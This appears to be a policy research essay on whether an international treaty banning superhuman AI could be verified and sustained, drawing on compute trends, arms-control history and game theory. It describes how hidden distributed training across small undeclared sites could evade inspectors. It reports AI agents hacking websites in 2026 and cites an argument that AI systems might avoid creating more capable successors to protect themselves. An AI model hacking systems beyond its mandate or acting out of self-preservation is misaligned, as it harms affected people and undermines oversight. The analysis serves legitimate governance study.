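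At first, the inspectors' task would be manageable. A secret project with 1,000 chips would take 16 years to match the largest model, and one with 100,000 chips would be easy to find. After three years of improvements in AI methods, 1,000 chips could do it in months, and the hidden military site with 2,000 chips described earlier could do it in three and a half months. Once methods had improved 500-fold, 16 chips could do it in two years, and the treaty doesn't require anyone to declare a cluster that small.

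Cheaper chips would make hiding even easier. At the rates Genewein and colleagues estimated, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 4.5 (1.5 × 3) each year. Newer chips also use less electricity for the same work, so satellites and power records would be less likely to reveal them. The treaty partly allows for this by counting computing power rather than chips, so one new chip can count as several H100s, but inspectors would still have to find the chip.

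### Training across many small sites

Large training runs normally keep all the chips in one place because the chips have to exchange data after every small step. In methods based on one called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine what their copies have learned. This takes much less communication, so an ordinary long-distance connection may be enough.

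These methods also tolerate unreliable connections. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), sites can drop out and rejoin during a run, and they can train on different kinds of data without harming the result. One team found that in some settings the methods outperformed ordinary training, and worked better as models got larger. If these results hold for frontier models, splitting up a training run may have little downside for developers.

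A company could rent 63 small offices and put 16 H100s in each, for a total of about 1,000 chips costing roughly $32 million at 2025 prices. If spreading the chips out did not slow them down, they would reach the treaty's upper limit in 12 days. The chips in each office would use about 11 kilowatts, too little to attract much attention.

The treaty's definition of a cluster includes chips that work together over a network, so this arrangement would be illegal unless the company declared it. But no single office would look suspicious, and inspectors would probably have to find it through sales records or an informant. Slower cables between declared chips would also be a weaker safeguard, because developers could use the same methods to train over them. Banning further research on distributed training would help only a little, since developers have already published methods that work.

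A government that wanted to train AI on 100,000 H100s in undeclared groups of 16 would need 6,250 sites and thousands of people to maintain them. Distributed training is therefore most useful to projects that need only a few thousand chips, and better methods would make those projects more capable every year.

### Gains after training

Someone who already has a frontier model can improve it without training another from scratch. Developers do this by training finished models to reason through problems, giving them better tools and letting them work longer on each question. Early reasoning models did about as well on some science and mathematics tests as models trained with ten times more compute but without those methods. Epoch AI cites an earlier estimate that individual post-training improvements often help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30.

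A new improvement of that size could make a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP match one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would block some of these improvements, but not those that need little or no training. Companies have already used many of the known methods on their best models, so they can't gain the same benefit from them again.

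Running existing models would remain legal, and a model not quite good enough for a job might be able to do it if its owner let it compute for longer. The models that existed when a ban began would therefore matter a great deal. If governments waited another two years, developers would have better models to improve and learn from.

### Lower limits or fewer chips

The simplest response to better methods is to lower the limit. MIRI's treaty allows this, and inspectors would test newly trained models to measure how much ability a given amount of compute produced. If methods improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years, which is less than half of what the treaty would initially let anyone use without asking permission.

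The limit on undeclared chips would have to fall too. If it started at 16 H100s and fell threefold a year, it would reach a single chip after two and a half years, or after about a year and a half if it fell sixfold a year. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual processors, and eventually powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do that and think it would be wrong to try. Lower limits are therefore useful for only a few years.

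Governments could go further by destroying existing AI chips and closing the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, according to Scher and colleagues. Other countries would have much longer to notice and respond. With fewer chips, researchers would also find it harder to test new methods.

Removing chips would cost everyone the benefits of existing AI, and Scher and colleagues thought monitoring would be good enough to make removal unnecessary. But monitoring only shows what people do with chips while the treaty is in force. If a country expelled the inspectors, it would still have its chips, and years of better methods would have made them more useful. Removing chips is therefore the stronger option if the ban has to last for decades. Even then, ordinary computers would remain, and sufficiently good methods could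 make them dangerous.

### Whether research can be policed

Restricting research is the only one of these responses that addresses the cause of the problem, but ideas are much harder to control than chips. Chips are physical objects that use electricity, so inspectors can search for them and confiscate any they find. This doesn't work for ideas, because anyone can have one, people can copy it easily, and a researcher can't be made to forget it.

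Some kinds of research would be fairly easy to control. New chip designs need factories, specialised machines and large teams, so inspectors could monitor a limited number of companies. Today's pace of AI research also depends on public conferences, open publication and billions of dollars. If governments banned publication and funding, most researchers would probably find other work, and the rest would learn from one another much more slowly.

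Limits on chips would help too. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers need large experiments to find out which are worth using. An unfamiliar method in the code for a declared training run would be evidence of forbidden research. This would catch people who tried to use a discovery openly, but a secret project wouldn't submit its code.

Improvements to training data would be especially hard to police. The treaty covers new ways of choosing and generating data, but it also encourages work on medicine, science and industrial automation. People working on these would collect, clean and generate data in much the same way as people trying to improve general-purpose AI. An inspector might not be able to tell which purpose a project served until somebody trained a model on the data.

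AI systems could make a ban harder to maintain by doing AI research themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers may be able to automate this research relatively early, which would speed up algorithmic progress. Interviews and employment records would be much less useful for verifying a ban if a few people could direct thousands of AI systems doing the research.

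A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests much more efficient methods are possible. A small group looking for such methods might fail, but inspectors would be unlikely to notice the group.

So a research ban would probably slow progress a lot without stopping it. Even that could make a big difference to how long the limit lasted:

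| Yearly improvement under a research ban | Time to close a gap of 500 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 15 years |
| 1.2-fold | 34 years |
| 1.1-fold | 65 years |

Nobody has good evidence about which row is most realistic, because governments have never tried to stop research on general-purpose AI. A rate between 1.2 and 2 seems plausible if the major powers enforced the ban seriously and AI systems couldn't yet do most of the research. A fixed limit would last a century only if methods improved by no more than about 6% a year and there were no major breakthroughs.

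### What the ban's designers claim

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last only until developers can build superintelligence safely, but they admit that even this may not be practical. They also discuss how leaders might fear a secret project enough to consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

In November 2025, they claimed more specifically that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. If methods have improved three- to sixfold a year since then, developers can now do with the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP about what took 3 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP then. DeepSeek's V3 and gpt-oss-120B, which both exceeded the limit, were trained with roughly that larger amount. To provide the same protection today, the limit would have to be about 2 to 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

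A ban with a fixed compute limit and no control over research would probably prevent superhuman AI for only a few years, or about a decade if superhuman AI needs far more compute than anyone has used. If governments also restricted research, kept lowering the limit and removed most AI chips, the ban could plausibly last for several decades. A permanent ban is very unlikely to hold unless AI methods reach a natural limit before they reach superhuman ability, because every future government would have to keep enforcing it while the necessary hardware became smaller and easier to hide.

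## What earlier bans on weapons and technologies achieved

Governments have kept several bans in place for decades, which is some evidence of how long a ban on superhuman AI could last. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for controlling AI, because both have binding rules and inspectors. The bans on biological weapons, ozone-destroying gases and human cloning are less obvious comparisons, but they show how bans work without inspectors, or when obeying them requires little sacrifice.

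### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from acquiring them. In return, the five promised to work towards disarmament, and every member may build nuclear power stations. The treaty has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

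A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes specialised plants. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure these materials, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. In one recent year they spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The agency can't punish anyone, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*. It can only report violations to the UN Security Council.

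Nuclear weapons have spread much less than experts expected. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, collected decades of forecasts and found that most were too pessimistic. In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. A month later Kennedy publicly warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. In 1966 the analyst Leonard Beaton thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995.

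Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, China, India, Israel and South Africa built bombs, though South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never built any.

The NPT deserves only part of the credit. Yusuf points out that early forecasters often assumed any country able to build a bomb would want one. By one estimate, Canada could have built one from 1957, but its government opposed the idea long before the NPT existed. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues credit a combination of treaties, American promises to defend allies, and sanctions in *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020). The legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started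 or considered.

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all broke the NPT's rules. Iraq built enrichment equipment in secret during the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. Inspectors and foreign governments discovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to give inspectors much wider access. The inspectors then dismantled it. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because its intelligence agencies wrongly believed the weapons programmes had restarted.

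Inspectors caught North Korea much earlier, in 1992, when their measurements suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. By 2020 it had an estimated 20 to 60 weapons, according to Sokolski's *Has the NPT's Future Run Out?* (2021). Better detection would not have helped, because no government was willing to risk a war to stop North Korea.

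An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Sanctions led to a 2015 deal under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites 17 months later, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

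Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% that weapons normally use. The IAEA can no longer tell whether Iran has diverted any of it, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The bombing damaged Iran's facilities but left inspectors knowing less about the uranium. Anyone planning to enforce an AI treaty with airstrikes would have to expect the same problem.

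The NPT required much less of the countries that already had nuclear weapons. About 12,187 warheads remain worldwide, most of them American or Russian, down from a Cold War peak of roughly 70,000. The United States and Russia made many of the cuts under separate treaties that had their own inspections. Russia halted the inspections in 2022 and suspended the last of these treaties, New START, in 2023, blaming Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

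A ban on superhuman AI would have to restrain the United States and China themselves, so New START may be a better guide than the NPT. New START's inspections of American and Russian nuclear forces worked for about a decade and ended when relations between those two countries broke down.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects factories and watches members destroy their stocks. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

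The major powers lost little of military importance by giving up poison gas. Soldiers can protect themselves from it with masks and suits, the wind can blow it back, and conventional explosives are usually more useful. Governments with nuclear weapons could also threaten an enemy with something far more powerful.

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve agent, near Damascus in August 2013. It then joined to avoid American airstrikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it hadn't given up everything, and its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017. Syrian forces also repeatedly used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that water companies need. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria. The main punishment from the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, was to suspend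 some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, including its vote.

The treaty also allows the kind of short-notice challenge inspection that MIRI wants for AI. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member asked for one, even though several accused others of cheating. Such inspections may not deter much cheating if governments are afraid to request them.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable as weapons, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

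The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that claimed to develop vaccines and medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and could produce anthrax and smallpox by the tonne. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some prominent Western scientists believed them.

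American officials were suspicious but had little idea of the programme's size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. It had stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years despite its enormous staff. In the earlier example of a secret data centre, whistleblowers had a 30% chance of exposing it each year, which looks much too high for a closed state like the Soviet Union.

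Inspection would have been difficult because the equipment that grows anthrax can also make vaccines. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' secrets. AI companies have similar secrets and would probably raise the same objection.

### Ozone-destroying gases

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Every UN member has joined, and production of the listed gases has fallen by about 99%. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

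Countries report how much they produce and trade, and scientists can check these reports by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam manufacturers were using the gas illegally. Chinese authorities began closing illegal plants, and emissions soon fell. The cheating probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery by a few years at most.

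The protocol had several advantages over the weapons treaties. CFCs had no important military use, and chemical companies could earn money by selling replacements. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Members also restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

### Cloning and gene editing

Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, but no binding worldwide treaty forbids it and nobody inspects laboratories for it. Thirty years later, no one has credibly shown that a cloned person exists, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Cloning is inefficient and often produces unhealthy animals, which has probably discouraged people as much as the laws have.

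Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, partly because parents and doctors already had safer ways to keep HIV from babies. A Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. The court also confirmed the birth of a third edited baby.

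In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, estimates that tens of thousands of people could edit embryos on their own. He says almost nobody breaks this taboo because they would lose their funding and their colleagues' respect. He concludes that a ban on superhuman AI wouldn't require monitoring everybody.

The taboo hasn't been hard to keep, though, because most parents have little to gain from editing embryos. They can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening them. Biologists held back for much less time from a more useful technique, combining DNA from different organisms. They paused some of these experiments in 1974 but resumed them within about two years under new safety rules, and drug companies now depend on the technique.

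### How superhuman AI compares

| What is banned | Hard to hide? | Substitutes | Military value | Commercial value | Would one violation defeat the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly | A nuclear-armed ally | Very high | None, but reactors are valuable | No |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Conventional weapons | Fairly low | None, but the ingredients are valuable | No |
| Biological weapons | No | Nuclear weapons | Uncertain | None, but the equipment is valuable | Only if it caused a pandemic |
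| CFCs | Yes | Other gases | Very low | Moderate | No |
| Cloned or edited babies | No | Embryo screening | None | Small so far | No |
| Superhuman AI | Only at large sites | Specialised AI, in part | Very high | Enormous | Quite possibly |

Optimists emphasise that few companies can make advanced chips and that large data centres are hard to hide. In this respect AI is more like uranium enrichment than germ warfare. But the amount of uranium a bomb needs depends mainly on physics, and the IAEA has for decades used a figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The computation needed for a given AI ability falls severalfold a year, so an AI project becomes easier to hide over time in a way that a bomb project doesn't.

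Substitutes would help an AI ban less than they helped the CFC ban. The specialised AI that Scher and colleagues would still allow could provide some of the benefits of superhuman AI, but a company that wanted to automate all office work, or an army that wanted to out-plan its enemies, would not find it a good replacement.

Optimists also argue that a shared danger would remove the motive to cheat on a ban, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same argument. Countries had a similar common interest in protecting the ozone layer. But nuclear war was also a shared danger, and the nuclear powers kept their weapons because each thought its own arsenal made it safer. A leader who expected to control superhuman AI might likewise think that having it would make their country safer. The argument therefore works only if leaders believe that nobody could control superhuman AI.

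Sceptics doubt that governments can suppress a technology as profitable as AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) compares AI to the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of textile machinery and stopped skilled workers from emigrating, but the technology spread anyway. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed to America with the designs in his head and soon built spinning machines in Rhode Island. An AI researcher could take ideas abroad just as easily.

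Nuclear power partly answers the sceptics. Bourgon and his interviewer both point out that regulators in several countries slowed it dramatically even though it was valuable. However, those countries could burn coal and gas instead, and other countries kept building reactors.

AI is much easier to copy than any weapon. Someone who steals a model, unlike someone who steals a nuclear bomb, can copy it, run it on any suitable computer and give it to others. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that if anyone created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it. This would be a much larger task than monitoring the places where people train new models.

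The most important difference (last column of the table) is that a ban meant to prevent superhuman AI fails the first time somebody builds it. The NPT is still useful although North Korea has the bomb, because every country that goes without one makes nuclear war less likely.

India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built their first nuclear weapons since the NPT came into force, an average of one country every 14 years. If people built superhuman AI in defiance of a ban at the same average rate, the chance of no violation in *t* years would be e^(−*t*/14). The ban would have roughly an even chance of lasting ten years and a 12% chance of lasting thirty.

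Of these four countries, only North Korea was a member of the NPT while it worked on a bomb. Counting that case alone gives one failure in 56 years. At that rate, a ban would have a 59% chance of lasting thirty years. But a ban on superhuman AI would also have to stop countries that hadn't joined it. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the first superhuman AI might be harder to build than a bomb that other countries had already tested.

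### Bans that people forget

Well-known treaties that are still in force make bans look more successful than they have been, because governments rarely sign treaties they expect to fail and historians pay more attention to agreements that lasted. Other attempts failed. In 1139 the Catholic Church forbade Christians to use crossbows against one another, with little effect. In 1899 several European powers promised not to use shells that spread poison gas, but both sides used huge numbers of them in the First World War. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later.

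Maas warns in Verfassungsblog that people remember the dangerous weapons that governments built and forget those that they didn't, such as the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Restraint may therefore be more common than it looks. But some governments dropped these projects because they were expensive or useless, so those cases don't show that anyone could resist a technology as valuable as AI.

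Lists of successful restraint are similarly limited because they leave out the cases in which people went ahead. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, for example, collects cases in which people had a strong reason to pursue a technology and didn't, including geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). The list is useful for finding out why people hold back, but it can't show how often they do.

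Maas doesn't think his examples make restraint on AI likely. Governments found it easier to abandon projects that would take many years and earn nothing along the way, especially if a single institution was in charge. AI companies compete with each other and already sell what they have built.

### Slowing and stopping

These cases are fairly good evidence that governments could slow the development of superhuman AI. Sanctions, inspections and export controls have made acquiring nuclear weapons much slower and more expensive. Iran began secret weapons work in the late 1990s and still had no known bomb in 2026. If the major powers seriously committed to a ban on superhuman AI, a delay of a decade or more would be in line with what they have achieved before.

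There is much less evidence that bans could stop superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares point to eighty years of managing nuclear weapons, and suggest that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. But ten countries, including South Africa, built nuclear weapons in that time. The nuclear, chemical and biological treaties all came after countries had already built the weapons, so they are not evidence that a ban can prevent a first success. Among these five cases, only human cloning has gone decades without a first success, and very few people have ever had much to gain from cloning a person.

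## Whether the major powers would agree to a ban and keep it

A ban could prevent superhuman AI only if the United States and China both joined. Either government could stop AI development on its own territory, but neither wants to stop while the other continues. Whether they would stop together depends largely on what their leaders think superhuman AI would do for the country that built it.

### A prize or a shared danger

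Suppose each government can either stop or continue. The table ranks the four outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first.

| United States | China | If superhuman AI is a prize | If it is a shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Stops | Continues | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Continues | Stops | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Continues | Continues | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

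If leaders see superhuman AI as a prize, they expect its builder to control it and gain a huge military and economic advantage. The United States then does better by continuing, whether China stops (4 instead of 3) or continues (2 instead of 1), and the same is true for China. Both countries therefore continue and get 2, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

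If leaders see superhuman AI as a shared danger, they expect that even the country that builds it might lose control of it. They would then prefer no race to winning one, so each government wants to stop if the other does. But if the other continues, the danger remains, and a government that stops has no influence over the result and might lose to its rival. This is an assurance game, in which the main obstacle to a ban is mistrust.

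The cadets and staff at West Point told Chalmers that holding back would give the lead to a foreign power. They could have been thinking of either game, because in both, the best American reply is to continue if China is certain to continue. But they assumed that the other country wouldn't stop, which a treaty is supposed to change.

### How much danger would be enough

Leaders don't have to be certain of a catastrophe to prefer a ban. Let *V* be the value of being the only country to build superhuman AI, *D* the harm if it caused a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of that catastrophe. A country's expected gain from continuing alone, compared with both countries stopping, is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*. If *p* is greater than *V* ÷ (*V* + *D*), this is negative and stopping together is better.

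If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the prize is good, a risk of about 9% is enough for a leader to prefer a ban. If the two are equally large, the risk has to exceed 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a leader who sees a 5% chance of killing everyone. He would want a ban only if he thought that outcome was more than 19 times as bad as the prize was good. Most people would probably think so, but a ruler who expected to lose power without superhuman AI might not.

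A government might even stop alone if it thought racing made a catastrophe much more likely. In an invented example, winning is worth 1, losing to a rival −1 and a catastrophe −10, and the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if only the rival continues and 30% if both race. Stopping alone is then worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−10), or −2.8. Racing with an even chance of winning is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−10), or −3. If the difference between the two risks were slightly smaller, racing would be the better choice.

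The two governments may also disagree about whether superhuman AI is a prize or a danger. If American leaders see a prize and Chinese leaders see a danger, the United States will keep developing it, and China will continue because the United States does. A ban therefore requires both governments to fear superhuman AI and to believe that the other does too.

### What inspections would change

In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if a government loses something when inspectors catch it cheating. Suppose the rankings in the table are yearly gains. A country that obeys the treaty gets 3 a year. A country that cheats gets 4 a year until inspectors find its secret project, after which both countries race and get 2 a year. If discovery takes a year, the cheating country gets 1 more than it would by obeying in that year and 1 less in every later year, so it does worse by cheating if the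 treaty would otherwise have lasted more than two years. If discovery takes five years, it does worse only if the treaty would otherwise have lasted more than ten.

But superhuman AI might give its builder a permanent advantage. A country that finished it before inspectors found the project would not need to worry about later punishment. Inspectors therefore have to find a project well before it can succeed. They might have several years to find the hidden site with 2,000 chips described earlier, but better methods of building AI would shorten that time.

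Inspections would be more useful in the assurance game, because neither government would want to cheat if it trusted the other to stop. If *q* is the probability that the other country stops, stopping is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) and continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so stopping is better when *q* exceeds one half. Good inspections could raise *q* above that level, but repeated false alarms could lower it again.

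*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race in which each team can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger increases when teams know more about one another's progress. If the treaty later collapsed, the race that followed could be more dangerous because inspectors had told two governments that they were almost level.

### The ban as a survival story

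*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, analyses the ways humanity could survive if sufficiently powerful AI would otherwise destroy it. In one of these, "cultural plateau", people ban the research that would make AI that powerful. The paper considers survival over thousands of years, so a ban that delayed such AI by only a few decades would not count as success.

A ban would last that long only if nobody had a good reason to abandon it. Cappelen and colleagues consider three places to draw the line. Governments could allow current systems but forbid more powerful ones, though the boundary would be unclear. They could ban machine learning altogether, the method that produces dangerous systems. Or they could ban artificial computation, for instance by outlawing programming languages. A wider ban would be easier to define, but people would have to give up much more.

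The paper argues that a ban faces three obstacles. First, governments don't agree that AI threatens humanity's existence. In an interview the paper quotes, Dario Amodei says that countries can redirect whole industries in an emergency, as they did in the world wars, but that AI's danger is still "a line on a graph". Second, governments and companies have strong reasons to continue, because AI is profitable and many engineers want to build it. Third, giving up further progress will become harder as people come to depend on AI at home and at work.

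The third obstacle is the race to build superhuman AI, which could continue even if everyone agreed about the danger. A developer that succeeds gets most of the benefits, but everyone shares the risk. If one developer stops, its rivals keep creating that risk. This is close to the prisoner's dilemma, except that those racing may know they are endangering themselves.

Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways to overcome these obstacles. One is that people might decide after long public debate that superhuman AI is too dangerous, much as they came to reject slavery. Another is that leaders might support a ban for selfish reasons, because new AI could upset the arrangements that keep them in power. This motive could matter in an authoritarian country, where public opinion has less direct influence. But these leaders might also want to use superhuman AI to watch and control their citizens.

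AI systems might persuade people to stop building more capable ones. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that advanced AI systems may not want to improve themselves, because a more capable successor could threaten them as well as humans. But a system able to persuade rival governments might already be close to superhuman, so its advice could come too late. Leaders could also suspect it of having its own motives.

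### Could an accident create the will?

The remaining route to a ban is an accident that frightens governments into acting. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could convince people that AI is dangerous and give rival governments an obvious thing to ban, such as the ability that caused it. That would make it easier for governments to agree without first settling every other question about AI.

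The accident would need to be large enough to change people's minds, but larger accidents are less likely. An invented example shows why medium-sized ones may matter most:

| Accident | Chance per year | Chance that it leads to a ban | Combined chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Medium | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Enormous | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% |

An AI system would also have to be clearly responsible, and the fault would have to be hard to fix. Otherwise people could blame the operators, or correct the fault and carry on. Cappelen and colleagues add that a narrowly avoided disaster might be enough, and that supporters of a ban might even fake one. Faking one would be dangerous, because if other governments found out, they would have less reason to believe the next warning.

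Fear has restrained some technologies but not others. The Hindenburg disaster of 1937 ended the use of large passenger airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States, although it injured nobody. Yet governments have banned neither cars, which kill more than one million people a year, nor most sources of air pollution, which kills about seven million. Airships and reactors also had substitutes, which made them easier to give up. None of these examples shows that fear can restrain a technology for a thousand years.

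The events of 2026 were a small test of the accident theory. OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other companies reported similar incidents, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. AI was clearly responsible, but the damage was limited and companies could promise better safeguards. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, which is far less than a ban.

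Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects something similar with military AI. He told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that fatal mistakes would happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, governments may respond to the first few accidents by learning to manage AI's failures rather than by giving it up.

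### Pausing, pacing and prohibiting

Public appeals to restrain AI often ask for different things. A pause stops some work for a limited time, pacing lets the work continue more slowly, and a prohibition forbids it permanently or until certain conditions are met. Only a prohibition could prevent superhuman AI for long, although a pause might give governments time to negotiate a prohibition.

The best-known call for a pause is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked developers not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the leading companies kept training larger models.

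The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition, with the conditions about safety and public support mentioned earlier. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. This unusually broad support makes a ban look less partisan. But the statement is only a few lines long and doesn't explain how governments would verify or enforce the prohibition.

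In 2026 the discussion moved towards pacing AI development. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, but neither company promised never to build superhuman AI.

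At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and it is weaker than the pacing Amodei asked for because it doesn't commit the companies to slow down.

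Some American politicians want a ban. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027, according to VOA. Her proposal is far from becoming law, and an American law would not stop Chinese developers.

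### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Trump has mostly described AI as a prize. Daily Sabah reports that he has repeatedly rejected far-reaching international rules, warning that they could hold the United States back in its race with China. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as saying at a press conference in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI of any kind, short for "super intelligence". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the United States had to stay ahead because American laboratories were its best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

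Trump has said he would accept some regulation of AI. He told leaders at the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that people needed to manage carefully, though he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he said he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, both wanted moderate safety regulations. He would not accept any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported. A ban on superhuman AI would almost certainly destroy that much, since investors expect much of AI companies' value to come from more capable systems.

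China's government speaks more favourably about international rules, but it hasn't called for a ban either. Xi has asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, according to Daily Sabah. In September, when American executives were asking for slower development, China's foreign ministry rejected the idea and warned against spreading panic, 观察者网 reported in *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). Chinese officials may suspect a slowdown would preserve the American lead.

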